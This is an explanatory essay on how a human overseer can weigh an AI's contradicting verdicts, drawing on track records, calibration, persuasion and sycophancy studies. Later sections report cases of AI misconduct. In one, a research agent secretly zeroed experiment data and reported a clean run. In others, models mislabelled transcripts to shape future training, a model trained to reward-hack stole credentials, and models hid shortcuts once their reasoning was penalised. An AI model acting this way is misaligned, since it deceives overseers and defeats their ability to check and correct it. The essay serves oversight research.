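Claude Opus 5.5 knows the most and would be the best choice for someone who wanted as many correct answers as possible, but a contradiction from Argon deserves more weight. A contradiction is always an answer, never an admission of ignorance, so its weight depends on how often the model is right when it answers. Suppose a person is right on 80% of the questions that a model answers, and their mistakes are independent of the model's. When only one of them is right, it would be the model 85% of the time if the model is Argon, but only about half the time if it is Claude Opus 5.5.

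These are deliberately hard questions of fact, and the figures won't apply to code review. The figures also go out of date quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, so the rise to 59% in November was the second large change in about ten weeks. Google's rate nearly tripled between Argon and Carbon while its accuracy rose by ten points. An overseer who finds that an AI says when it doesn't know should therefore assume this only of the version they observed.

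### Does the AI's stated confidence help?

The reviewer could ask the AI how sure it is. Research generally finds that an AI's stated confidence is informative but often too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Their average confidence was 88% and their average accuracy was 79%, and answers given with more confidence were more often correct.

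The models were underconfident on easy questions and most overconfident on hard ones, as people are. In one task, they guessed how long a person would live, given the person's sex and current age, and estimated how likely the guess was to fall within a certain number of years of the truth. When the margin was only one year, their confidence averaged 34%, but the true probability was about 10%. One explanation is that difficulty lowers accuracy directly but affects confidence only through an imperfect sense of how hard the question is.

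This is a problem for overseers, because the AI probably contradicts them more often on hard questions. The exception is questions that are hard for the overseer but easy for the AI.

Newer models vary a good deal. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them by the squared difference between their stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing at random among four options while always claiming 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average. The two best models scored 0.103, and five did worse than random guessing. The most accurate model didn't have the best score. However, the score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, and the top-ranked model, Claude Opus 4.6, was consistently less confident than it should have been.

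*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit from September, found that an OpenAI model's stated confidence was about 98%, while its accuracy was about 82%. Anthropic's model was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. The gap between confidence and accuracy was largest for the conjectures, where the estimated chance of success given by the model that Khaitan and colleagues tested averaged 62%, but the model resolved only 10% of the 87 problems. Its confidence was still somewhat useful because it tended to be higher for the problems the model later solved.

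The reviewer can correct for this by using the AI's record in place of its stated confidence, as she would with the AI that always claimed 99.9%. If its past claims of 98% have been right 82% of the time, such a claim should raise her credence in a flaw from 0.2 to 0.53, not to 0.92. Without a record at that level of confidence, she can't make the correction, though she may still know which of the AI's warnings to look into first.

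### The overseer's own record

The reviewer's track record can have all the same problems as the AI's, and it is usually worse. A company that buys an AI system will often test it, but few professionals have had a hundred of their judgements independently checked, and many would struggle to produce ten. The reviewer can't rely on remembered successes instead, because a flaw she missed looks like a correct verdict if nobody exploited it. Her record also goes out of date as she gains experience or moves to an unfamiliar program. It measures her independent judgement only if she wrote down her verdicts before she saw the AI's.

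If the overseer has no record of her own, she can start from the average accuracy of reviewers with similar training, which is a better starting point than her own impression of her ability. She can give that average the weight of a few cases and update it as her results come in. It would be a mistake to demand a long record from the AI while taking her own competence for granted, or to assume she is less accurate than the AI because only the AI has a published score.

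High confidence needs the most evidence. Starting from a uniform prior, a reviewer who feels 99% sure would need 98 checked verdicts at that level of confidence, all correct, to expect to be right 99% of the time. If she has only 20, all correct, her expected accuracy is 21 out of 22, or odds of 21 to 1. If an AI with 95% accuracy then contradicts her, the chance that she is right is about 53%, not the 84% implied earlier by her stated confidence.

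## Are the AI's arguments, and its refusal to back down, further evidence?

The reviewer can use a track record to judge how much weight to give a bare verdict. But an AI that reports a flaw will usually explain why, and it will answer her objections. Either the explanation or the answers could move her credence beyond the 0.83 she reached from the two records alone, when flawed and safe changes were equally common. We assume for now that the AI is trying to get the answer right, so it misleads her only when it is mistaken.

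### Verdicts and arguments

The AI's verdict is evidence of a flaw because the AI is usually right, but its argument is evidence if the premises are true and support the conclusion, whoever came up with it. Suppose the AI writes that the program copies a customer's message into memory without checking its length. The reviewer can read the code and send an overlong message to a test copy of the program. If she gets back another customer's data, it no longer matters whether the AI is right 95% of the time or 5%. She would be just as sure if a tool that tries random inputs had found the message.

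Most checks are less conclusive. If the overseer finds no mistake in a subtle argument, she may have missed one, and she can use the AI's record to estimate how likely the argument was to contain one. So the AI's reliability matters less the better she can check its arguments, and it stops mattering only when her check leaves no room for error.

Once she has confirmed that the length check is missing, treating the AI's verdict as additional evidence would mostly count the same evidence twice. If the AI explains every verdict, the verdicts behind its 95% record all came with explanations, so the mere fact that it offers one today is not further evidence.

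An argument can also lower her credence in the AI's verdict. If the AI's case depends on an outsider being able to reach the function, and she knows that a setting blocks outside access, she has learned that the AI overlooked something, which she could not have learned from the verdict alone.

### A proof that contradicted the experts

Arguments can be checked most thoroughly in mathematics. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can approach, and it can't be below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. Decades of work lowered the best known upper bound from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. According to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), opinions about whether it is 2 came down to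 "a sense of how the world should be".

In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI formalized the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI also packaged the statement for Comparator, a tool that confirms that a formal proof establishes exactly a given statement from Lean's three standard axioms. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the auditors rebuilt the formal proof and that two separate checkers accepted it. A mathematician who had been 95% sure that the exponent was 2 could change her mind without asking how often the AI had been right before.

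The AI's record still matters for anything the checker doesn't cover. In October, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts because of a sign error. They came from the same collection of AI-generated mathematics, but OpenAI hadn't formalized them.

The checker certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. As with the 100 conjectures, someone still has to read the definitions to make sure that the statement means what people think it means. Maier found them short and readable. Programs can use constants, inputs, addition, subtraction and multiplication, each operation counts as one unit, and the exponent is the lowest growth rate that such programs can approach. The definitions leave out division, which the theorem in OpenAI's manuscript allows, and no checker would have detected this difference. It hardly affects the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in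 1973 that programs over infinite fields can do without division.

Reading a page of definitions takes much less expertise than following a 111-page proof, but people who want to know why the result is true need to read more than the definitions. Human researchers found their own proofs of the first half of the result, a method that reaches 9/4, and Shpilka (2026) wrote an account for other specialists, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

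The reviewer's successful attack has the same limit as the formal proof. It shows for certain that the test copy leaks data, but she still has to check that the test copy has the same settings as the program customers use.

### How much is a convincing argument worth?

Often the reviewer can't check the argument and can say only that it sounds right. How much this should move her depends on a likelihood ratio:

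chance that she finds the argument convincing if there is a flaw ÷ chance that she finds it convincing if there isn't

A skilled arguer makes both chances high, so the ratio is close to 1.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) provides figures for a rough estimate. People took a quiz with two possible answers to each question, while a persuader argued for the right or the wrong one, chosen at random. When the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, people chose the answer it argued for 88.6% of the time if that answer was right and 45.7% of the time if it was wrong, a ratio of 1.9. If the same ratio held for the reviewer, a convincing argument would raise her probability of a flaw from 0.83 to 0.90 (from odds of 4.75 to 1 to about 9.2 to 1). An unconvincing argument would change her estimate more.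 People resisted 11.4% of the arguments for right answers and 54.3% of those for wrong ones, a ratio of 0.21, which would lower her probability to about 0.50.

Even 1.9 is too high, because many quiz takers would have given the right answer anyway. Those who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Those who talked to Claude got about 69% right, averaged over true and false arguments, so hearing a good case for a randomly chosen side didn't help them answer correctly.

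*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the reviewer's situation, because in its final round the AI always argued against the answer the participant had already given. The AI changed participants' minds 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong. The difference could easily be chance, but the ratio of the first rate to the second is no better than 1. Participants' average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. On these figures, a reviewer who finds the AI's argument convincing should stay at 0.83.

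Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that true answers were easier to argue for than false ones only when participants were already very confident. So a reviewer may learn something from how convincing she finds an argument if she knows the code well, but almost nothing if she barely understands it, which is when she most needs help.

In both experiments, the researchers told the AI to argue for answers they knew were wrong. An AI that aims at the truth might notice a gap in its argument while writing it out and withdraw the claim, so the arguments it does present should be better evidence than these ratios suggest. But it will sometimes miss the gap and defend the mistaken claim as fluently as its other claims.

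### What makes AI arguments persuasive

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) points out that invented facts may persuade people as well as real ones. True claims may therefore be no easier to argue for than false ones, even though more evidence supports them.

The largest study of the subject suggests that an AI's persuasiveness depends most on how many checkable claims it makes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in Britain, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive. Other tactics, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values, worked less well. Models that made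 more checkable claims tended to persuade more people.

The extra claims were often false. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than ten, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A typical conversation therefore contained more than nine false claims, up from about two at most. People responded to the number of claims, whether or not they were true. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling another model to make things up didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

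Other superficial features seem to matter. In the quiz experiment, Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote 14. Liu and colleagues link part of Claude's advantage to words such as "completely" and "totally". Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

The reviewer should therefore give a report no credit for its length or the number of facts in it. If the AI gives twelve reasons to think the change is flawed, she can look for the one the conclusion depends on and check it. The other eleven can't support the conclusion if that one fails, and they hardly matter if it holds up.

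### Does seeing the AI's reasoning help?

Many systems show users some of the text they generate before they answer, called a chain of thought, or a summary of it. It can look like a record of someone working through a problem. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that it encourages people to see the system as a thinker to whom they could hand over a judgement. On their account, people defer when they also believe that the system knows more than they do. Seeing it as a thinker may not be enough, since people see toddlers as thinkers too but don't ask them to calculate a dose of medicine.

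Lack and colleagues ran no new experiment to test their argument, but they cite medical studies that support part of it. Explanations often changed how much weight clinicians gave an AI's advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. In one study, an explanation contradicted established medical facts, and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Expertise seems to offer some protection. When researchers showed people AI-written explanations of skin diagnoses, laypeople relied on the AI too much, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

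A code reviewer can benefit from asking an AI system for its reasons because she can check them against the code. If the reasons mention a missing length check, she can see whether the code has one. Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be discouraged from asking models to give reasons for their answers. That goes too far for code review, though it makes more sense for a user who can't check what the system writes. They are right that a chain of thought may not reflect how the system reached its answer, so the reviewer shouldn't take careful-looking reasoning as a sign of a careful process.

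### What does the AI's reply to an objection show?

Suppose the reviewer can't settle the matter from the argument, so she tells the AI that she disagrees. Its reply is evidence about the code only if the AI stands by its right answers more often than its wrong ones. If it gives in to every objection, she learns nothing about the code from its retreat or its agreement, because it would have agreed with the opposite view as well. She also learns nothing from its persistence if it never gives in.

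In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how 14 models respond to disagreement. They asked 210 questions on subjects such as health, law and history, each calling for a fact, an explanation or advice. After each answer they sent a scripted challenge. The challenges ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false", and none contained new evidence. Combining the questions with different challenges gave 2,310 scenarios and 32,340 replies.

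| What the model did with its claim | Share of replies |
| --- | --- |
| Kept it | 65.0% |
| Softened or adjusted it | 18.4% |
| Abandoned it | 15.1% |
| Replaced it with another | 1.5% |

An AI judge sorted the replies, and even human judges often disagreed about whether a model had kept a claim or softened it. They agreed more often about whether it had held on to the claim or abandoned it. By that measure, the models held on about 83% of the time, but GPT-5.2 abandoned 0.8% of its claims while a small, older DeepSeek model abandoned 40%.

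About a third of the models' replies contained an apology, but 58.7% of those kept the original claim, so an apology was a poor guide to whether a model had dropped the claim. Stronger challenges drew more apologies. If the AI tells the reviewer she is absolutely right, she should read on to see whether it still reports a flaw.

About 96% of the factual answers were correct before the challenge, so the study mostly shows how models respond when a correct answer is challenged. To interpret a reply, the reviewer also needs to know how models respond when a wrong answer is challenged. Giving up a correct answer under pressure is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to go along with the user. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from right to wrong regressive and a change from wrong to right progressive. If only regressive changes counted against a model, one that never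 changed its answers would get a perfect score.

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent models 200 questions, then pushed for a particular answer three times in a row. When a question had a correct answer, they always pushed for a wrong one. The models accepted false claims about simple facts only 1.3% of the time. On hard logic puzzles, where refuting the wrong answer meant combining at least four clues, they accepted it in 29.7% of conversations. Most of those concessions came on puzzles the model couldn't reliably solve, where it gave in 35.5% of the time, compared with 3.5% on puzzles it could.

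If those rates applied to the reviewer's AI when it was right and when it was wrong, she could use them to update her starting odds of 4.75 to 1 that the AI is right, a probability of 0.83. If the AI gives in, she should divide those odds by about ten, which lowers the probability to 0.32. If it holds on, she should multiply the starting odds by 96.5 ÷ 64.5, or about 1.5, which raises the probability to 0.88. Giving in is much stronger evidence than holding on, because these models usually held on even when they couldn't solve the puzzle.

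The figures come from models with their reasoning switched off. Yang and colleagues also tested two of the models at maximum reasoning. Neither accepted a wrong answer in any of nearly 1,200 conversations about reasoning problems, and both solved almost all the hard puzzles. The reviewer would learn nothing from such a model's persistence that she couldn't have learned from its accuracy.

Other tests have found much higher rates of sycophancy. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), models that work with images gave sycophantic answers 58% of the time under the most effective kind of pressure and 45% of the time under appeals to authority. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared three ways of suggesting a wrong answer. The worst reduced performance by 34% and the others by 11% and 7%. Some otherwise strong models became highly vulnerable when the suggestion came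 with a misleading justification written by a model. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that each test fixes its own wording, number of turns and choice of whether to name an answer. This is one reason the results differ, and it means a published rate may say little about how the reviewer's AI responds to the way she objects.

### Which objections should change its answer?

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) sets two conditions for calling a system non-sycophantic. The system's answers must not change under pressure alone, and they must change when the evidence does. A system that ignores everything the user writes would meet the first condition and fail the second.

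The first condition is slightly too strict. If the AI knows that the reviewer is right 80% of the time, it should treat her disagreement as evidence, just as she should treat its disagreement. By the earlier calculation, an AI that was 95% sure of a flaw should drop to about 83% when it learns that she sees none. But it should do this only once, since she adds no evidence by repeating herself. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, repetition worked at least as well as fallacies or emotional appeals, and 84% of the final concessions first appeared after the first push.

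| What the reviewer writes | What a truth-seeking AI should do |
| --- | --- |
| "I think it's safe." | Lower its confidence a little and keep its verdict |
| The same again, more angrily | Nothing further |
| "I've done this for twenty years." | Adjust only if this changes its estimate of how often she is right |
| "A setting blocks outside access to this function." | Reconsider, and withdraw if the flaw depends on outside access |
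| "A setting blocks outside access to a different function." | Keep its verdict and explain why the setting is irrelevant |
| "Line 40 already checks the length", when it doesn't | Keep its verdict and point out the mistake |

She can try these objections on past changes whose flaws testers have already confirmed or ruled out. She should include changes the AI judged correctly and changes it judged incorrectly, and measure how often it stands by its answer in each group. She needs both rates to interpret its reply to the same objection on a new change. She can also ask it to suppose that a setting blocks outside access, and see whether it revises its answer when it should. When she wants its independent opinion, she should ask whether the change is safe and keep her own view to herself.

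An AI's refusal to back down can be strong evidence when the overseer's objection is good. In the earlier example, the AI flagged ten changes where the setting blocked outside access, and only two of them were flawed. Suppose that when she mentions the setting, the AI withdraws seven of the eight false alarms and stands by both real flaws. If it stands by its warning about one of these changes, the chance that the change is flawed rises from 20% to 67%, even if she can't follow the AI's explanation.

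## What if the AI may not be trying to tell the truth?

An AI may report a flaw in safe code because it misread the code, or because the report serves some purpose other than informing the reviewer. The calculations so far have allowed only for misreading. To account for the second possibility, the reviewer has to separate the AI's accuracy from its honesty, meaning whether it reports its own best assessment. People can have either without the other. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) describes a creationist teacher who reliably tells her students that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, although her faith may prevent her from believing it.

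An AI steers if its answer depends on what it will lead people to do, and not only on the evidence. This doesn't require beliefs or intentions, only that the answer would change if the consequences changed and the evidence stayed the same.

### Why a clean record doesn't settle it

Suppose testers have checked 1,000 of the AI's verdicts and found 950 correct. One hypothesis is that the AI is honest and right 95% of the time everywhere. Another is that it is right 95% of the time where someone can check, and gives false answers where nobody can. Both predict the same record, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. If the reviewer gave the second hypothesis a probability of 10% before she saw the record, she should still give it 10% afterwards. A longer record of the same kind would reduce the error from small samples, but it still wouldn't help her distinguish between the two hypotheses.

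The record rules out an AI that gives false answers indiscriminately. It also shows that the AI is competent, but competence is reassuring only in an honest source. Brecka (2024), in *Epistemic Autonomy, Trust, and Conflicts of Interest*, discusses the philosopher Justin McBrayer's example of a used-car salesman, who gains when the buyer doesn't learn what is wrong with the car. McBrayer argues that the salesman's expertise makes matters worse, because experts are better able to deceive.

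### How much a small suspicion matters

Suppose today's change belongs to a class that the company can't check, and the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI steers towards the false answer on this class. Otherwise it is honest, and its mistakes are independent of hers. As before, she is right 80% of the time, an honest AI is right 95% of the time, and flawed and safe changes are equally common. Out of 1,000 situations like this one:

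| | AI honest (900) | AI steering (100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They disagree and the AI is right | 171 | 0 |
| They disagree and the reviewer is right | 36 | 80 |

They disagree in 287 situations, and the AI is right in 171 of them, so the probability that it is right falls from 0.83 to 0.60. It is steering in 80 of the 287, so a disagreement raises her estimate of the probability that it is steering from 10% to 28%. An honest AI contradicts her 23% of the time, but one that always gives the false answer contradicts her whenever she is right, which is 80% of the time. Each disagreement therefore multiplies the odds of steering by 80 ÷ 23, or about 3.5.

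| Suspicion before the disagreement | Suspicion after it | Chance that the AI is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.82 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 28% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 47% | 0.44 |

If the overseer's prior probability that the AI isn't trying to tell the truth is about 16%, she and the AI are equally likely to be right. If it is higher, she should think the AI is probably wrong, even though the AI has the better record on everything anyone has checked.

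The result depends mostly on how likely the AI is to falsify today's answer. If a steering AI gave false answers to only one in ten questions of this class, a 10% chance that the AI is steering would have the same effect as the 1% chance in the table. How well the AI can identify the false answer matters much less. If it reverses its usual verdict, and so gives the true answer by accident 5% of the time, the probability that its answer is right rises only from 0.60 to 0.61.

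The overlap between the reviewer's and the AI's honest mistakes also matters little when the AI may be steering the reviewer. When the reviewer and the AI shared most of the AI's mistakes, the AI was right in 94% of disagreements. With a 10% suspicion of steering, that falls to 62%, close to the figure for independent mistakes. Measuring the overlap would therefore help a company little if it had no idea whether the AI was honest.

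Being contradicted gives an overseer no warning that an AI is steering her if she can't judge the question at all. If the reviewer were no better than a coin toss, an honest AI and a steering one would each contradict her half the time, so a disagreement would leave her suspicion at 10%.

### Testimony from an interested party

An AI with a goal would usually favour a particular answer, whether or not it is true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI is steering towards approval and so reports every change in this class as safe. If it reports a flaw, it can't be steering that way, and the reviewer should give its warning the full 0.83. If it clears a change that she has flagged, the probability that it is right is 0.62, or 0.50 if the chance of steering is 20%. So she needs to consider which verdict might serve the AI's goal before deciding how much to discount the one it gave.

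Philosophers have discussed predatory experts, an extreme case of interested testimony. *False Authorities* (Jäger, 2024) quotes Lackey's definition of them as those "who use their epistemic authority as a cover for predatory behavior" within their field. Lackey's main example is Larry Nassar, a doctor for the US women's gymnastics team who sexually assaulted hundreds of girls and young women. Nassar had real medical training, so a test of his competence would not have exposed him.

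In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Lackey objects that preemption seems to oblige a patient to believe her doctor when he falsely tells her that an abusive procedure is standard practice. Hexsel replies that preemption requires her to adopt the doctor's beliefs, which a lie doesn't reveal. Jäger denies that such a doctor is a genuine authority, because a genuine authority must reliably use their abilities to help people find the truth.

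Both replies preserve the definition of preemption, but the patient still has to judge whether the doctor is sincere before she can tell whether to defer. The strangeness of the procedure is part of her evidence about the doctor's sincerity. Similarly, a reviewer who isn't sure the AI is honest can't set aside her own reading of the code, because it helps her judge whether the AI is steering her.

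Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. How much the reviewer can learn from it depends on how closely the sender's aims match hers. Suppose the damage from a flaw is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the AI chooses the report that brings her estimate closest to 0.1 above the truth. She can't take an exact figure at face value, because the AI would add 0.1. If she subtracted 0.1 to compensate, it would add 0.2.

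A rougher report can still be believable. If "low" means below 0.3 and "high" means above it, she will estimate 0.15 on hearing "low" and 0.65 on hearing "high". When the true damage is exactly 0.3, the AI's target is 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates. The AI therefore does better by reporting "low" when the damage is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, so she can believe either report. If the AI favoured estimates 0.25 or more above the truth, she could learn nothing even from a report this rough.

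An interested party can also mislead her without stating anything false, by choosing which facts to report. Suppose a safe change passes each test with 95% probability and a flawed one with 70%, independently. If the reviewer picks five tests and the change passes all of them, this is 4.6 times as likely for a safe change as for a flawed one. But if the AI runs twenty tests and shows her only five passes, she learns almost nothing, because it could nearly always find five passes among twenty, even for a flawed change. She should ask for the other fifteen results, and if the AI withholds them, she should suspect that they were failures.

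*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of selective reporting in a simulated AI lab. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as a research agent, had objected to an experiment to remove part of a model's internal representations. It secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros, then reported that the run had finished without errors. It disclosed the replacement only when the project lead asked whether the summary left out any local changes. A specific question can therefore uncover facts that a summary omits, at least when the AI won't deny them.

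### Which questions call for suspicion?

Lange suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they don't face social or economic pressures. That is plausible for most code. An AI has no obvious reason to misreport a flaw in a page that displays opening hours, for example. But the argument is much weaker when the answer affects the AI's own training, evaluation or permissions. An overseer should be more suspicious about a change to the program that logs the AI's actions than about a change to the page of opening hours, even if the two look equally technical.

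Lynch and colleagues tested this by varying the consequences of a model's answer. They showed models transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an operator's instruction, such as a request to help with mass surveillance, and asked them whether that model had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". In one condition, the researchers told the models that transcripts with this label would be used to discourage similar behaviour in future models. In another, they said that transcripts labelled "compliant" would be used this way.

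| Model | Wrong when the correct label would discourage refusals | Wrong when the consequence was reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

Both conditions used the same transcripts, so the models can't have misread them more often in one than in the other. Some models wrote in their reasoning that the correct label would train future models to obey harmful requests. Their motive was arguably good, but the labels would still have misled anyone who relied on them. Giving the models an option to decline reduced the wrong labels, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave one in 26.7% of cases.

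Models from other companies gave the wrong label much less often, between 1.1% and 14.4% of the time for the four whose figures Lynch and colleagues highlight. That doesn't show they are more honest in general, because the researchers chose subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Other subjects might have led a different company's models to give more wrong labels. The reviewer would need to run the test on her own AI, with questions from her own work.

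### What do current models seem to be after?

Much of the evidence about motives concerns how models respond to being graded. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, deliberately trained a Claude model on 80 sets of tasks that it could pass by cheating. In later simulations, it stole credentials and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key. But it appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or no way to earn a high score through misconduct. The researchers found no evidence that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research.

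*Why do models task game* examined models that pass a task's check without doing what the user intended. DeepSeek v4 Pro did this more or less often depending on what it believed about oversight and the grader's ability. So a reviewer should consider simpler motives as well as elaborate plots. An AI that has learned to satisfy graders might report a flaw because reviewers tend to reward reports that look thorough.

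Lynch and colleagues did find more deliberate sabotage, but mostly in one model. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 took one secret action in 20 runs, and the other ten models took none in 200 runs combined. The reviewer can't use these rates as a prior for her own AI, because the researchers were searching for scenarios that produced failures. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's newer model didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit it, though in rare cases during training the model tried to game its grading.

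The reviewer may be able to spot steering by reading the AI's written reasoning. The models that mislabelled transcripts often stated their motives there, as did the model trained to cheat. But developers can accidentally train a model to stop mentioning its motives. Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

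Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. Signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline.

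The reviewer can use these figures to estimate how much clean reasoning should reassure her, assuming that steering goes unmentioned as often as those shortcuts did and that an honest AI's reasoning never looks suspicious. Her suspicion after the disagreement was 28%. If she then reads the reasoning and finds nothing wrong, it should fall to 4% using the rate from the start of training, but only to 12% using the rate from the end. She therefore needs to know whether the developer has trained the model on what it writes in its reasoning.

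### Can suspicion become an excuse?

A reviewer who suspects the AI of steering can explain away any evidence in its favour. She can say that a deceiver would want a good record, and that an AI whose reasoning looks honest must have learned to hide its motives. She could then reject every answer she dislikes and feel careful. Such dismissal leads to more mistakes. Even with a 10% chance of steering, she would expect 14.5 wrong calls in a hundred if she always followed the AI, compared with 20 if she always followed her own judgement.

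Brecka argues that a false belief in a conflict of interest is not a proper reason to lower trust. Someone at a used-car lot who mistakes a passer-by for a salesman may have an excuse if the man is wearing the staff hat and shirt, but not if the judgement was a reflex. McBrayer accepts that a conspiracy theorist who believes the government has a conflict of interest has a reason to distrust what it tells the public, but he thinks the theorist's mistake is the belief about the conflict.

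The reviewer can guard against this by writing down how likely she thinks steering is for each class of question before she sees the AI's answers. A contradiction should then multiply her odds of steering by at most about 3.5, however unwelcome it is. She should apply the same suspicion to answers she likes. If she gives steering a prior of 10%, the chance that she and the AI are both wrong when they agree rises from 1.3% to 4.1%.

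She also needs evidence that could change her mind, such as a surprise audit of questions the AI would have thought nobody could check. Suppose a steering AI would falsify one in five of its answers to such questions, so that it would be right 76% of the time instead of 95%. If testers audit twenty answers and all are right, a 10% suspicion that the AI is steering falls to about 0.1%. But if a steering AI would recognise nine in ten of the audited questions as tests and answer those honestly, the same result lowers her suspicion only to about 7%. An AI might realistically recognise tests, since Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that the scenario might be one.

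The reviewer can also repeat the experiment by Lynch and colleagues on a small scale. She gives the AI the same code change in two separate sessions, telling it in one that reporting a flaw will restrict its permissions and in the other that reporting a flaw will expand them. If its verdict changes with the consequence, she can tell it is steering the outcome without knowing whether the code is flawed. If the verdict stays the same, that is weaker evidence of honesty, because the AI may guess the real consequence whatever she tells it. Claude Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label 27.8% of the time when the prompt didn't mention the consequence.

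Developers can provide evidence that an overseer can't gather herself. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) considered an alignment audit and trials with model organisms, which are models that researchers give a fault in order to study it. If auditors who don't know about the fault find it in eight out of ten such models, and never raise a false alarm, a clean audit of the reviewer's AI should lower a 10% suspicion to about 2%. This assumes real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. Qi and colleagues warn that their cheating model's misalignment would have been very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests, so the audit needs to include tasks with a grader and a way to cheat.

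## How do people respond to contradiction by an AI, and what reduces both errors?

In experiments, people who see only an AI's verdict usually move too little towards it, even when the AI is the better judge. They also have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This second problem is harder to fix, because most remedies only make people follow the AI more often or less often, whether or not it is right.

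### Measuring reliance

Researchers often look for automation bias by counting how many of an AI's wrong answers people accept, but that count can include answers accepted without any bias. As the track-record argument showed, a reviewer who can't tell which disagreements to stand by does best to follow the better judge every time. If that judge is the AI and its mistakes are independent of hers, then in 40 of every 1,000 changes she will accept a wrong answer when her own would have been right.

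Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that researchers reach contradictory conclusions about the same people. In many studies, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed the AI more. Yet when researchers count the wrong answers these people accepted, they conclude that people relied on the AI too much.

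Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person ends up with the AI's answer, given that it differs from her own:

reliance = P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ her own answer)

The definition excludes cases where the person and the AI agree, because they don't show whether she followed the AI or her own judgment. Her decisions can then be compared with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always picks the answer more likely to be right. A real person can fall short by following the AI too often or too rarely overall, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. She can also follow it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

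Suppose the reviewer and the AI disagree about 100 changes. For 80 of them, both have the same information, and the AI is right about 76. For the other 20, the answer depends on a setting the AI never saw, and the AI is right about only 5.

| What the reviewer does | Times she follows the AI | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overrules it only where the setting matters | 80 | 91 | 0 | 0 |
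| Always follows it | 100 | 81 | 10 | 0 |
| Overrules it where the setting matters and in 20 other cases | 60 | 73 | 18 | 0 |
| Overrules it in 20 cases picked at random | 80 | 69 | 0 | 22 |

In the last row, the reviewer accepts about 15 wrong answers, which looks like automation bias, and rejects about 16 right ones, which looks like dismissal. But she follows the AI exactly as often as the ideal reviewer does. If she followed it every time, she would get 81 right. To do better than that, she has to notice when the setting matters.

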